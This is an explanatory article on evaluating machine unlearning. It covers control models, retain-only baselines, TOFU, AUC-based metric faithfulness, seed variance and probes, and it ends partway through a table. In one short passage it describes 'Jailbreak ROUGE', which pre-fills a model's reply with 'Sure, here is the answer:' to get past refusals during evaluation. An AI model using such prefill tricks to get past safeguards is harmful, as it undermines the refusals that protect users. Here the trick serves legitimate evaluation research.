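# Control Models and Baselines in Machine Unlearning Evaluation

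## What a control model is and why unlearning tests need one

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training examples from a trained machine learning model. Privacy law drives much of the demand. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act can compel a company to delete personal data. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey, *Machine Unlearning*, that deleting a record from the dataset is not enough, because an attacker can still extract information about it from the trained model. Developers of large language models also want unlearning because text collected from the web includes copyrighted work and hazardous knowledge.

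The forget set contains the examples whose influence must be removed, and the retain set contains those whose influence should stay. Training on both sets produces the target model, which an unlearning method then alters to produce the unlearned model. Researchers usually want the unlearned model to match a retain-only model, which is trained by the same recipe on the retain set alone. Papers also call the retain-only model the retrained, oracle or gold-standard model.

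Xu and colleagues state the goal formally. Write A for the training procedure, D for all the training data and F for the forget set, so that A(D − F) is retraining without the forget set. Training involves random choices, so A yields a distribution over possible models. Unlearning is exact if

K(P(unlearned), P(retrained)) = 0,

where P is the distribution of a model's weights and K measures how far apart two distributions lie. It is approximate if K stays under some tolerable threshold, and a weaker version asks only that the outputs match, whatever happens inside the model. Retraining meets the definition trivially, but for a large model it costs far too much to repeat at every deletion request. Practical methods are shortcuts, such as a short round of extra training that deliberately raises the model's error on the forget set, and somebody then has to check whether the shortcut worked.

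### Why a score cannot be read alone

The obvious check is to ask the unlearned model about the forget set and score its answers. For example, one question in the *TOFU* benchmark (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is what genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The reference answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." A common metric, ROUGE-L recall, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the length of the reference, which is ten words here. Three possible answers score as follows.

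| Answer | Gives the fact? | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|
| Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Romance. | No | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| Historical fiction. | Yes | 2/10 = 0.2 |
| I do not know the answer. | No | 1/10 = 0.1 |

The wrong answer scores four times as high as the right one because eight of the ten words come from the template. The third answer could come from a model that lacks the fact or from one that still has the fact but has learned not to output it.

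Template credit is large in practice. Maini and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, on samples of their invented biographies. It scored 0.364 before training on any of them and 0.985 after. Phi-1.5, a smaller model from Microsoft, scored 0.440 before and 0.869 after. If Llama-2-7B scored 0.40 after unlearning, comparison with 0.364 would suggest that almost none of the information remained, whereas the score alone could be mistaken for two fifths remaining. For Phi-1.5, 0.40 would be lower than its score before it trained on the biographies.

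Better metrics reduce this problem. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, score only the words that carry the fact, because a model can predict common template phrases whether or not it retains the knowledge. Maini and colleagues propose the Truth Ratio, which compares the probability of a reworded correct answer with the average probability of several wrong answers built on the same template, so that credit for the template largely cancels. Neither method accounts for guessing or related knowledge. A model can guess an author's genre correctly because there are only so many genres, and historical fiction is a reasonable guess. The prompt used to generate TOFU's authors also asked for names that fit each author's birthplace and gender, so the name alone is a clue to both.

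Low scores are just as ambiguous. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Doshi and Stickland in which paraphrasing the questions could raise the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) uses the term "spurious unlearning" for cases where metrics drop almost to zero but the model's reworded answers still contain the sensitive information. A low score can also mean that the model is broken. After two rounds of one unlearning method, Llama-2-7B answered a question from Maini and colleagues about an author's future with a phrase that ended "running running running", which would score badly on much else besides the forget set. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), which covers models that take images as well as text, also warns that a falling forget-set score may reflect suppressed output or general damage,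 with the knowledge still there.

### Controls in experimental science

Laboratory scientists handle this kind of ambiguity by adding conditions whose result they already know. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a search for compounds that stop bacteria from forming biofilm, the protective layer around a colony. Alongside the candidate compounds, the researchers test a positive control, an antibiotic known to block biofilm completely. If biofilm grows anyway, the assay cannot detect inhibition. They also leave some bacteria untreated as a negative control. If biofilm fails to grow there, something other than the compounds is suppressing it, and the candidates' results are suspect too.

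The more the two sides of a comparison have in common, the more precisely it isolates the cause of a difference. Hunter and colleagues use coffee's effect on blood pressure as their running example. Comparing coffee with drinking nothing measures the combined effect of the fluid, the caffeine and every other compound. Comparing it with water removes the effect of the fluid, but isolating the caffeine requires a comparison with decaffeinated coffee.

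Epidemiologists mostly cannot create a version of an exposure that lacks only the suspected active ingredient, so they look for a variable that already behaves like one. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised the term "negative control" in that field in 2010. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) restate the two conditions in *Negative controls and how to use them*. The control must have no causal link to the exposure or outcome under study, and it must share the sources of bias that could distort the result of interest. A variable that meets only the first condition is useless as a negative control. *Causal inference with observational data* gives a well-known example. Smoking is associated with suicide, and a causal link is plausible. Smoking is associated just as strongly with homicide, where a causal link is not plausible, so some shared background factor probably produces the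 homicide association and may well produce the suicide association too.

### From variables to models

Unlearning researchers have an advantage over epidemiologists because they can train their own controls. A negative control is a model known to lack the target information, so a sound test should detect none. It should match the trained model in everything else that could affect the score: the same starting model, the same amount of training, and text of the same form on similar subjects. A positive control is a model known to hold the target information, so a sound test should detect it, even if the model learned the facts in a different format.

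The untrained Llama-2-7B is a poor control because it differs from the fine-tuned model in more than its knowledge of the invented authors. It also hasn't been trained on TOFU's long, self-contained answers, so the gap between 0.364 and 0.985 reflects both facts and style. A retain-only model has been trained on answers in that style about other authors, but it has never seen the forget-set names and questions. With this control, a metric that responds only to familiarity with those names and questions would still appear to detect facts.

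Training a control on text that contains the names could close that gap too, but it makes the two conditions harder to meet together. One TOFU question asks what comes next for Raven Marais "in terms of their literary career". A control trained on this question with a false answer becomes familiar with the name, but it also learns from the question that Marais has a literary career. A closer match rules out more alternative explanations and makes the control more likely to learn some of the target information. If a metric then gives the control a high score, the metric may be bad or the control may have learned some of that information, and one cannot tell which from the score alone.

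A control can also pass for the wrong reasons. *Negative controls*, an epidemiology methods paper, notes that a near-zero result on a control may come from opposing biases that cancel out, and that a control can indicate a bias that is absent from the comparison of interest. In unlearning, a training run could teach a control the answer style, which raises its score, while damaging it in general, which lowers it, and so produce a reassuringly low score. One response is to use many imperfect controls instead of one good one. Bots and colleagues describe a framework by Schuemie and colleagues that drops the requirement of shared bias and estimates the spread of systematic error from a large set of negative controls, with 37 in one original application and 67 in the other. The pools of models now used to test unlearning metrics take a related approach, though their builders also try to match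 the form of the training data.

### TOFU, the usual test bed

Most of the numerical evidence on controls comes from TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, 4,000 pairs in all. The target model is an ordinary language model further trained on these pairs. Since the authors are invented, the model could have learned about them only from this further training, so a researcher who leaves an author out knows that the resulting model lacks that author's facts.

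In a first draft of 50 author profiles, GPT-4 gave most authors birth years in the 1970s, very often 1975, and filled the book titles with words such as "echoes" and "whispers". A model trained on some of these profiles could have guessed much about the others, which could have spoiled the design. Maini and colleagues therefore fixed birthplace, birth year, genre, parents' occupations and other attributes in advance and drew title words from a catalogue of real books, which made the profiles much more varied. This lowers the score a model can reach by guessing about authors it was not trained on, but not to zero.

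TOFU comes with three forget sets. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) gives their sizes as 2, 10 and 20 authors, or 40, 200 and 400 question-answer pairs. The largest, forget10, matters most for work on controls. It leaves a retain set of 180 authors and 3,600 pairs, called retain90. Further questions about real authors and world facts test whether unlearning has damaged the model elsewhere. TOFU also supplies a paraphrased correct answer and five false ones for evaluation questions, which are used to compute the Truth Ratio.

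Clean negative controls are easy to make here because the model learns the facts in a short final stage of training on a small dataset. They are harder to make for a fact that a model picked up somewhere in trillions of words of web text. Dorna and colleagues, who build on TOFU, concede that benchmarks of this kind may not reflect how models learn and unlearn in realistic conditions.

### Measuring separation: the AUC

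With some positive and negative controls, a researcher can measure how well a metric separates the two groups. The standard measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, showed radiologists that this area is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one. For models, it is the probability that a random positive control scores higher than a random negative control. The AUC is 0.5 for chance performance and 1 for perfect separation.

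The area under the ROC curve (AUC) can be calculated without drawing the curve, by comparing every positive control with every negative control. Each pair earns 1 point if the positive scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise, and the AUC is the average. For example, if a metric gives three positive controls 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three negative controls 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the nine pairs earn 7.5 points, so the AUC is about 0.83.

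| | Negative 0.6 | Negative 0.4 | Negative 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive 0.4 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The points add up to 7.5 over nine pairs, so the AUC is 7.5/9, or about 0.83. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it.

Replacing the three negatives with models that had no training on text of this form, and that score 0.1 each, raises the AUC to 1 because every positive now scores higher than every negative. The metric and the positive controls are the same as before. An AUC therefore depends on both the metric and the particular controls used, and easy negatives will make a poor metric look better than it is.

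### Judging a model and judging a metric

Researchers use controls in two ways, which require different comparisons. To judge an unlearned model, they assume the metric is reliable and compare the model's score with that of a control, normally the retain-only model, aiming for a match. A score well above the control's suggests that information remains, while a score well below it suggests over-unlearning, meaning that the model behaves differently from one that never trained on the forget set. That difference can itself reveal that someone tried to remove something.

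Dorna and colleagues test a metric by applying it to control models, whose training history they know. They use 30 positive models, which hold the facts in question, and 30 negative models, which lack them. The metric's faithfulness is its AUC, the share of the 900 positive-negative pairs in which it ranks the positive model higher. ROUGE scored 0.79, so it failed to rank the positive model higher in about one pair in five. The error rate is at least that high when ROUGE is used to certify an unlearned model, and it may be higher, because none of the 60 control models had been through an unlearning method. An unlearned model may still hold facts that it has been trained to suppress, and neither group of controls represents that state.

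## Retraining without the forget set

A retain-only model shows what the target model would have been like without the forget set in its training data. To make one, a researcher removes the forget set and repeats the target model's training from the same starting weights. If those weights were random, as they often are for small image classifiers, this means training from scratch. If they came from a pretrained model, as in TOFU, the researcher repeats only the fine-tuning.

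Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) retrained a model without the forget set for DUSK, a benchmark of five documents about invented professors. They made the target model by training LLaMA-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, on all five documents for five epochs (passes through the data). They then trained a fresh copy of LLaMA-3-8B on four of the documents with the same settings.

### What has to match

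The original and retrained models should differ only in whether their training data included the forget set, because any other difference will look like an effect of the forget set. Keeping the architecture, starting weights, learning rate, batch size and loss identical requires only care. The number of training steps and the order of the data are harder to match, because deleting examples changes both.

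With TOFU's largest forget set and 32 question-answer pairs per step, five epochs take 625 steps on all 4,000 pairs and about 565 on the 3,600 retained ones. Keeping the number of epochs fixed therefore gives the retain-only model about 10% fewer updates. If the number of steps is fixed instead, the model sees each retained pair about 11% more often. Jeung and colleagues kept the epochs fixed. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) did the same in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, where they trained image-and-text models for eight epochs with and without the forget set. The choice probably matters little when the forget set is 1% of the data, but it could matter more in DUSK, where the forget set is a fifth of the documents.

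Data order cannot match exactly either. Researchers control randomness with a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices a program makes. Two runs with the same seed start from the same weights, but shuffling 3,600 pairs puts them in a different order than shuffling all 4,000 does, so the two models soon train on different batches. Even identical data and seeds may not give identical models. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, seeded every random number generator in their software, but some gradient calculations on their graphics processors could still vary from run to run.

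### One retrained model is one draw

Exact unlearning means matching the distribution of models that retraining could produce, and a single retain-only model is one sample from that distribution. The unlearned model also varies, partly because the training of the target model is random. Running an unlearning method many times on one target model therefore misses the variation that comes from training the target model.

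Lanyon and colleagues measured how much this matters. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) and on CIFAR-20 (the same images in 20 broader classes). For each they trained 75 target models from different seeds, then ran each unlearning method ten times on every target model. If I is the number of target models and J the number of unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average score is

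(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J) / I,

where σ²_train is the variance that comes from training the target model and σ²_unlearn the variance that comes from the unlearning run. Raising J shrinks only the second term.

The effect is large for UNSIR, a method that damages a model's performance on the forgotten class and then repairs its performance on the other classes. When the forget set was a whole class, training contributed on average 38.6 squared percentage points to the variance in accuracy on that class, and unlearning contributed 22.9. Ten unlearning runs on one target model therefore give an average with a standard error of about 6.4 points, and more runs on that model would not bring it below 6.2. Ten runs on ten different target models require more training but reduce the standard error to about 2.5.

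Some methods showed the opposite pattern. Random Labels trains the model on forget-set images with wrong labels. When the forget set was a subclass, its unlearning runs contributed a variance of 43.4 and its training runs 7.2. Changing the training seed typically made the unlearned models vary more than the retain-only models did, so much of the noise in a comparison comes from the target model. Lanyon and colleagues also ran a small language-model experiment on TOFU's smallest forget set, with five target models. The results of gradient ascent, which raises the model's error on the forget set, covered nearly the whole possible range. Each target model had only one unlearning run, so this experiment cannot separate the two sources of variance. Training a target model took about ten minutes, so at this scale training time is a poor reason to use only one target model.

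Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026), in *SUPREME*, report how much the retain-only models themselves vary. They used 17,534 photographs of 105 celebrities and trained a new target model and a new retain-only model for each of ten seeds. The forget set was either every photograph of one person or a random 0.1% of the training images. They tested ResNet18 and ViT, a larger pretrained image model.

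| Retain-only model | Forget set | Accuracy on forget set (%) | Accuracy on retained test data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | One person | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 97.41 ± 0.12 |
| ResNet18 | Random 0.1% | 88.33 ± 8.47 | 97.69 ± 0.22 |
| ViT | One person | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 99.78 ± 0.03 |
| ViT | Random 0.1% | 90.00 ± 5.74 | 98.58 ± 0.13 |

The small size of the forget set explains most of the standard deviation of 8.47 points, so the figure is weak evidence that retraining is very unstable. Each seed draws a new random forget set of at most 18 images. At an accuracy of 88%, randomly sampling 18 images would alone produce a standard deviation of about 7.7 points. A larger forget set would help more than extra retraining.

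The same experiment shows that the reference can be noisier than the models under test. Andreou and colleagues ran a membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's outputs whether an image was in its training data, and recorded the share of forget-set images it labelled as training data. For ResNet18 with a random forget set, the retain-only models averaged 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.18. Three of the five unlearning methods scored 0.00 on every seed. The reported difference between these three methods and retraining was −0.06 ± 0.18, with all of the spread coming from the retain-only models.

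A noisy reference can still be better than a fixed pass mark. *RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026) used a membership attack in which 0.50 is chance, and counted an average accuracy within 0.05 of chance as a pass. On a German credit dataset with a forget set of ten records, the attack reached 0.70 against retain-only models that had never seen those records, so the fixed threshold would have rejected an exact deletion.

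### Pairing seeds

Evaluators can deal with randomness by averaging over many runs or by making the two models as alike as possible before comparing them. Cosma and Finke did the latter by giving each target model and its retain-only counterpart the same seed. They needed this pairing because they compared internal representations, the lists of numbers a network computes for each record just before its output layer. Two networks with different starting weights can perform the same task with their internal units arranged differently, so comparing those numbers directly would mean little.

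For each record x, they calculated the cosine similarity between its representation in the unlearned model and in the retain-only model. A similarity of 1 means that the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. They then defined a calibrated gap:

M₂ = mean similarity over the forget set − median similarity over the retain set.

The subtraction corrects for the two models differing somewhat even on retained records. A gap of zero means they agree as well on the forget set as on the retained records, and a negative gap suggests that some influence of the forget set remains.

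Cosma and Finke trained small networks on ten tabular datasets with ten seeds each, and tested four unlearning methods with forget sets of 1%, 5% and 10% of the data. All four methods passed the usual output checks, but the gap was negative in all 12 combinations of method and forget-set size, and statistically significant in 10. The average gaps were between −0.0008 and −0.0047. As a check, they computed the gap for 450 pairs of retain-only models, and the values centred near zero. The models in each pair had different seeds, so this check does not reproduce the paired comparison.

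A more serious weakness is that the comparison uses the mean for the forget set but the median for the retain set. Some retained records match poorly across the two models, and they pull the retain set's mean below its median. For one method, plain fine-tuning on the retain set, the difference was about 0.0013 with the smallest forget set. If a random group of retained records were scored as the forget set, its expected gap would therefore be about −0.0013. The forget set's measured gap was −0.0011. Cosma and Finke defend the median by arguing that poorly matched records would otherwise hide the signal, but the forget set's mean includes its own poorly matched records. When means were used for both sets, only 3 of the 12 results remained significant, and 5 changed sign.

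The pairing is also easily disrupted. The main experiments processed the whole dataset at every step, so data order could not affect the results. Cosma and Finke repeated the test with batches of 128 records, which is closer to how people train larger models, and the gap became positive for three of the four methods, at about +0.005 to +0.006. They attribute the reversal to batch order, which differs between the two models despite the shared seed. The calibrated gap is therefore usable mainly for small models trained on all their data at once.

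### Information that survives removal

In the celebrity experiment, the retain-only models correctly named about nine in ten of the people in photographs they had never seen. The retain set still contained other photographs of the same people, so deleting a photograph removed its influence without removing the models' ability to recognise the face.

Something similar happens when a researcher deletes a whole class. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers without one or more classes. These retain-only models never output a deleted class, so their accuracy on it is zero. Gao and colleagues then froze each network and trained a linear probe, a simple new output layer, on its internal features using labelled images from every class, including the deleted ones. The table gives accuracy on the deleted classes, with a Random Labels model for comparison.

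| Dataset and classes deleted | Target model, probe (%) | Retain-only model, output (%) | Retain-only model, probe (%) | Random Labels model, probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 class | 94.0 | 0 | 77.4 | 92.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 classes | 94.0 | 0 | 67.3 | 90.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 1 class | 75.0 | 0 | 85.2 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 classes | 75.9 | 0 | 60.9 | 72.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1 class | 60.8 | 0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
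| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes | 66.1 | 0 | 30.4 | 57.8 |

The retain-only models cannot have learned the deleted classes from the forget set. Gao and colleagues attribute their high probe readings to transfer, because features learned for telling cats from trucks also help to identify aeroplanes. The probe itself trains on labelled aeroplanes, so it can learn to identify them from those features. A high probe reading by itself is therefore not enough to show that an unlearned model has kept information from the forget set.

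The verdict on Random Labels depends on the comparison. If the expected probe reading is zero, it fails in every setting. Compared with the retain-only model, its reading is 11 to 27 points too high in five settings, which suggests that it left some information behind, but 6 points too low when the deleted data is a single CIFAR-100 class. Gao and colleagues look for methods whose probe readings fall below those of retraining. One of their modified methods, based on UNSIR, does so in all six settings, with a reading of 31.2% on a single CIFAR-10 class. This is over-unlearning if the aim is to match retraining, but an improvement if the aim is to make the class hard to recover.

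In text, the same fact may appear in several documents, and DUSK is designed around this repetition. Each of its five documents covers 72 invented professors, 60 who appear in all five and 12 who appear only in that one. Jeung and colleagues deleted one document and asked about both groups, scoring answers by word overlap with the correct answer.

| Model | Facts only in the deleted document | Facts also in retained documents |
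|---|---|---|
| Target model | 83.8 | 98.6 |
| Retain-only model | 5.2 | 98.3 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 |
| TAU | 27.5 | 33.5 |

The retain-only model lost almost all of the unique facts and almost none of the shared ones. If a test drew its questions evenly from the professors in the deleted document, the retain-only model would average about 83, and a reader who expected zero would conclude that the deletion had failed. NPO and TAU, two of the nine unlearning configurations in the study, kept too many of the unique facts and also lost shared facts that the other four documents still supported.

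Retain-only models can also answer forget-set questions using what they learned in pretraining. Khan and colleagues tested three models on multiple-choice questions from MMBench and ScienceQA, two benchmarks that pair images with questions. The retain-only models answered 77% to 85% of the forget-set questions correctly, compared with 95% to 100% for the target models. Unlearning could therefore legitimately remove only 14 to 21 points of the score.

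Duplicates can undermine the control. MMBench has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, because it repeats questions with the answers in a different order. Khan and colleagues found that a random split of 1,000 rows leaves copies of about half the forget-set questions in the retain set. Training on that retain set exposes the model to those questions, so it is no longer a negative control for them. Khan and colleagues removed the duplicates before training.

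Whether information that survives retraining is a problem depends on why someone wants the data removed. A person who withdraws a document may have no claim over facts that other documents also report, and retraining is then the right standard. If the goal is to remove hazardous knowledge, the model must lack it regardless of which data it came from. A retain-only model can still learn that knowledge from the remaining data, in which case an unlearned model that matches it also fails.

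### Objections to retraining as the standard

A model can be free of the forget set and still differ from the retain-only model, simply because it was trained with a slightly different learning rate or for an extra epoch on the retain set. Cosma and Finke cite Goel and colleagues for the conclusion that tests of indistinguishability from a retrained model are incomplete, meaning that a mismatch does not prove that information remains.

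In experiments by Khan and colleagues, 170 of 234 unlearned models still answered at least 70% of retained questions correctly. Of these, 132 were closer than the target model to the retain-only model in accuracy, but 159 were farther from it in internal activations. Khan and colleagues trained only one retain-only model for each combination of model and benchmark, so their results do not show how much the activations of two such models would normally differ. The mismatch in activations therefore may not mean that the match in accuracy is superficial. Evaluators can address this problem by training several retain-only models and counting a mismatch only if it is larger than the differences among them.

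Cosma and Finke cite another objection, from Thudi and colleagues, that comparing weights cannot certify unlearning. Training with and without a record may produce the same weights. Suppose a model is the average of its training data, and the data are 2, 4 and 6. The average is 4 with or without the middle record, so an auditor who sees only the finished model cannot tell whether the record was used. A developer who must prove that a record was left out therefore needs evidence about the training run. This is less of a problem for tests of what a model contains, since in this example the record had no effect that needed removing.

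Khan and colleagues use a retain-only model throughout but write that it "is not a gold-standard oracle", because the retain set may contain information related to the forget set and the model reflects one training recipe when others could be equally valid. They propose three checks to make before interpreting scores measured against it.

The first check, on the data, requires that the target model score at least 15 percentage points higher than the retain-only model on the forget set, that the two score within 3 points of each other on retained questions, and that no question appear in both sets. MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark of invented personal profiles, failed because the target model answered only 18.9% of forget-set questions correctly and the retain-only model 6.2%, a gap of 12.7 points. With so little to remove, differences between unlearning methods would be about as large as the sampling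 error. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the 15-point threshold is a judgement, and the benchmark would have passed with a threshold of 12.

The scorer needs checking too. One lenient rule accepted an answer if the correct option's letter appeared anywhere in it. When the prompt did not list the options, an MMBench model with no further training scored 0.87 on the correct letters and 0.84 on deliberately wrong ones. The rule also shrank the gap between the target and retain-only models from 18 points to 4, so a researcher would have concluded there was almost nothing to unlearn.

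The last check is whether the training code works as intended. When Khan and colleagues trained on a set of ScienceQA questions with correct code, accuracy on the forget set rose 31 points beyond any general improvement. They then introduced mistakes on purpose. Stopping after one epoch cut the gain to 2 points, and computing the loss over the prompt as well as the answer turned it into a 4-point drop. Both runs finished without an error message. These checks catch comparisons that could not have worked, but they do not measure how much the retain-only model would change with another seed or training recipe.

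### Exact deletions that a test misses

Even a perfect reference is of little use if the test cannot detect a deletion. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* by retraining models without one chosen item at a time. Each deletion was exact, so any failure to detect it was due to the test.

In the simplest experiment, the training data were the 256 combinations of 16 colours and 16 shapes. A generative model was retrained without one combination, such as the red circle, and 1,020 samples were drawn from it. A test had to flag that deletion at least 90% of the time, while raising a false alarm no more than 5% of the time for each of the other 255 possible deletions.

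Tests that counted colours and shapes separately detected none of the 256 deletions to this standard. This is because deleting either the red circle or the red triangle lowers the expected number of red samples from 64 to 60, but the actual number varies with a standard deviation of nearly 8. Tests that counted each colour-shape combination detected all 256 deletions from the same samples. A combination that is still in the training data should appear about four times, and the probability that it never appears is e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, which agrees with the average false-alarm rate that Luo and colleagues measured.

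They also proved a limit for tests that score each deletion with a weighted sum of shared measurements. Let n be the number of possible deletions, d the number of independent measurements, and ρ the largest score that a wrong deletion receives, as a fraction of the score for the right one. Then

d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²).

Separate colour and shape counts provide 30 independent measurements. With 256 possible deletions, ρ must be at least 0.172, so whatever the weights, at least one wrong deletion will score at least 17.2% as high as the right one. In the tests, the highest-scoring wrong deletion reached 77.5% of the right one's score with separate counts, well above this bound, and only 0.4% when combinations of colour and shape were counted.

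The problem also occurs beyond toy data. In an experiment with image classifiers, part of a study that used 502 models, 7.8% of the deletions became detectable only when the test used internal features that the output layer does not use. If an unlearned model and a retain-only model look alike on a test, the test may be unable to detect the difference. Checking the test on models with known deletions helps to rule that out.

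The choice of known deletions also matters. Luo and colleagues considered requests to delete two records out of 16, and asked whether a test could keep the score for every wrong deletion below 25% of the score for the right one. This was possible for all 120 pairs when the comparison models lacked two unrelated records, but for none when some of those models lacked one requested record and one unrelated record. A test that responds to the loss of either requested record can look reliable if it is never tried on models that lack only one of them.

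## Pools of models with and without the target facts

A metric can look better than it is if researchers test it on only one kind of control. Dorna and colleagues therefore tested 12 unlearning metrics on 60 control models that differ in training data, learning rate and length of training. Every model started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. The target facts are forget10, the 400 question-answer pairs about 20 of TOFU's invented authors. The test gives each metric a faithfulness score (its AUC on these models) and a cut-off for deciding whether a model counts as unlearned.

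### Building the pools

The positive and negative pools have 30 models each. Each model was trained on retain90, which contains the 3,600 pairs about the other 180 authors, plus one of the additions below.

| Pool | Added to retain90 |
|---|---|
| Positive | The original forget10 pairs, which makes the full TOFU dataset |
| Positive | The forget10 questions with reworded correct answers |
| Positive | Biographies of the forget10 authors |
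| Negative | Nothing |
| Negative | The forget10 questions with false answers |
| Negative | Biographies of randomly chosen celebrities |

For each of these six datasets, Dorna and colleagues trained models at five learning rates, from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights.) They saved one checkpoint after 5 epochs and another after 10, which gave 60 models, 30 in each pool. All are public in a collection listed on Hugging Face's *Open Unlearning* page, so other researchers can test new metrics on them.

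Dorna and colleagues write that the negative models trained on retain90 "along with" the two substitutes for forget10, the false answers and the celebrity biographies. Including retain90 matters because a model trained on the 400 false answers alone would have had a tenth of the full model's training and would never have seen the other 180 authors, so it would differ from the positive controls in much more than the target facts. The hosting company Featherless (2025) lists a released model whose name confirms the use of retain90 with the false answers, since it contains "retain90" next to "forget10_pert" ("pert" is short for "perturbed"). For the celebrity biographies, the evidence is the paper's wording, which treats both substitutes alike. With retain90 included, a false-answer model trains on 4,000 pairs, as many as a model trained on all of TOFU, and takes the same 125 steps per epoch.

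Dorna and colleagues used Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger Meta model, to write the reworded and false answers, and Google's Gemini to turn each author's 20 pairs into a Wikipedia-style biography. TOFU already supplies both kinds of answer, but some of the metrics use them for scoring, so they generated new ones for training. A control trained on the same false answers that the Truth Ratio compares with the correct one would have assigned them high probability, and the metric would have separated the pools too easily. The test questions are reworded too, because TOFU's own evaluation reuses the training questions and so gives credit for recognising their wording.

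### Why the pools need variety

A sound metric should depend only on the target facts, not on anything else about a model's training. A metric that depended only on the amount of training would have an AUC of exactly 0.5, because each of the ten combinations of learning rate and epoch count occurs three times in each pool, so both pools would get the same 30 scores.

A metric that responds only to the exact wording of the forget10 answers would give high scores to the ten positive models trained on the original pairs, but the other 20 positive models would tie with all the negatives. Its AUC would be (10 + 20 × ½)/30, or about 0.67. The table compares these hypothetical metrics with two others, on the full grid and on a smaller one containing only the models trained on all of TOFU and those trained on retain90 alone.

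| What the metric responds to | AUC, all 60 models | AUC, smaller grid |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Exact wording of the forget10 answers | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Names of the forget10 authors | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| The facts | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the smaller grid, metrics that detect wording or names rather than the facts look perfect. Models trained on the reworded answers and author biographies show which metrics detect wording, because these models have learned the facts in other words. Models trained on the false answers show which metrics detect names, because these models have learned the names but not the facts. Models trained on the celebrity biographies similarly show which metrics respond to any biographical text.

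The labels "positive" and "negative" describe whether a model's training data included the target facts, and nobody checked beforehand that each positive model had learned them. The most heavily trained models had five times the learning rate and twice as many epochs as the most lightly trained ones. A lightly trained positive model may have learned few of the facts, especially if it was trained on biographies, because the test asks for the facts as answers to questions. A good metric would give such a model a low score, which would lower the metric's AUC.

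### What the metrics measure

Let x be the question, y the reference answer and T the number of tokens in y, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. ROUGE is the overlap score used earlier for Carmen Montenegro's genre. Of its two variants, Paraphrased ROUGE uses a reworded reference answer, and Jailbreak ROUGE starts the model's reply with "Sure, here is the answer:" in case the model would otherwise refuse.

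Probability leaves out generation. It measures how likely the model finds the reference answer, token by token, when it has the question and all the correct earlier tokens:

Probability = [p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)]^(1/T).

The exponent 1/T, which Lee and colleagues write explicitly in their version of the formula, stops long answers from scoring low just because they are long. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.9, the plain product is 0.9 for a one-token answer and 0.12 for a 20-token answer, but Probability is 0.9 for both. Paraphrased Probability applies the same formula to a reworded correct answer.

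Dorna and colleagues define the Truth Ratio, which sets the reworded correct answer against a false one, as

Truth Ratio = p(correct) / [p(correct) + p(false)].

A model with no preference between the correct and false answers scores 0.5, and one that strongly prefers the correct answer scores close to 1. Maini and colleagues earlier used a different form, the smaller of p(correct)/p(false) and p(false)/p(correct). If one answer is three times as likely as the other, their form gives ⅓ whichever answer the model prefers, while the altered form gives 0.75 if the model prefers the correct answer and 0.25 if it prefers the false one. The earlier form works for comparison with a retain-only model but cannot measure how much a model knows.

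Exact Memorization is the share of tokens that the model would get right if it always had the correct text up to that point:

Exact Memorization = number of positions where the model's most likely token is the correct one / T.

Extraction Strength is stricter, because the model has to finish the answer unaided. Let k be the smallest number of opening tokens that a tester must supply before the model completes the rest of the answer word for word. Then

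Extraction Strength = 1 − k/T.

An example shows how these metrics differ. The reference is again the ten-word sentence that ends "in the genre of Historical Fiction", with each word counted as one token. Model A has learned the phrasing of TOFU answers but not the genre. It gives a probability of 0.95 to every correct word except "Historical", which gets 0.05, and the answer it generates ends in "Romance". Model B has learned the genre and gives 0.95 to all ten words. Model C has also learned the genre and gives 0.95 to "Historical", but with lighter training it has learned the phrasing less well, so it gives 0.6 to each of the other nine words. For the Truth Ratio, the false answer has "Science" in place of "Historical", and the original sentence replaces the reworded one. Models A, B and C give "Science" probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.01.

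| Metric | A: lacks the fact | B: has the fact | C: has the fact, lighter training |
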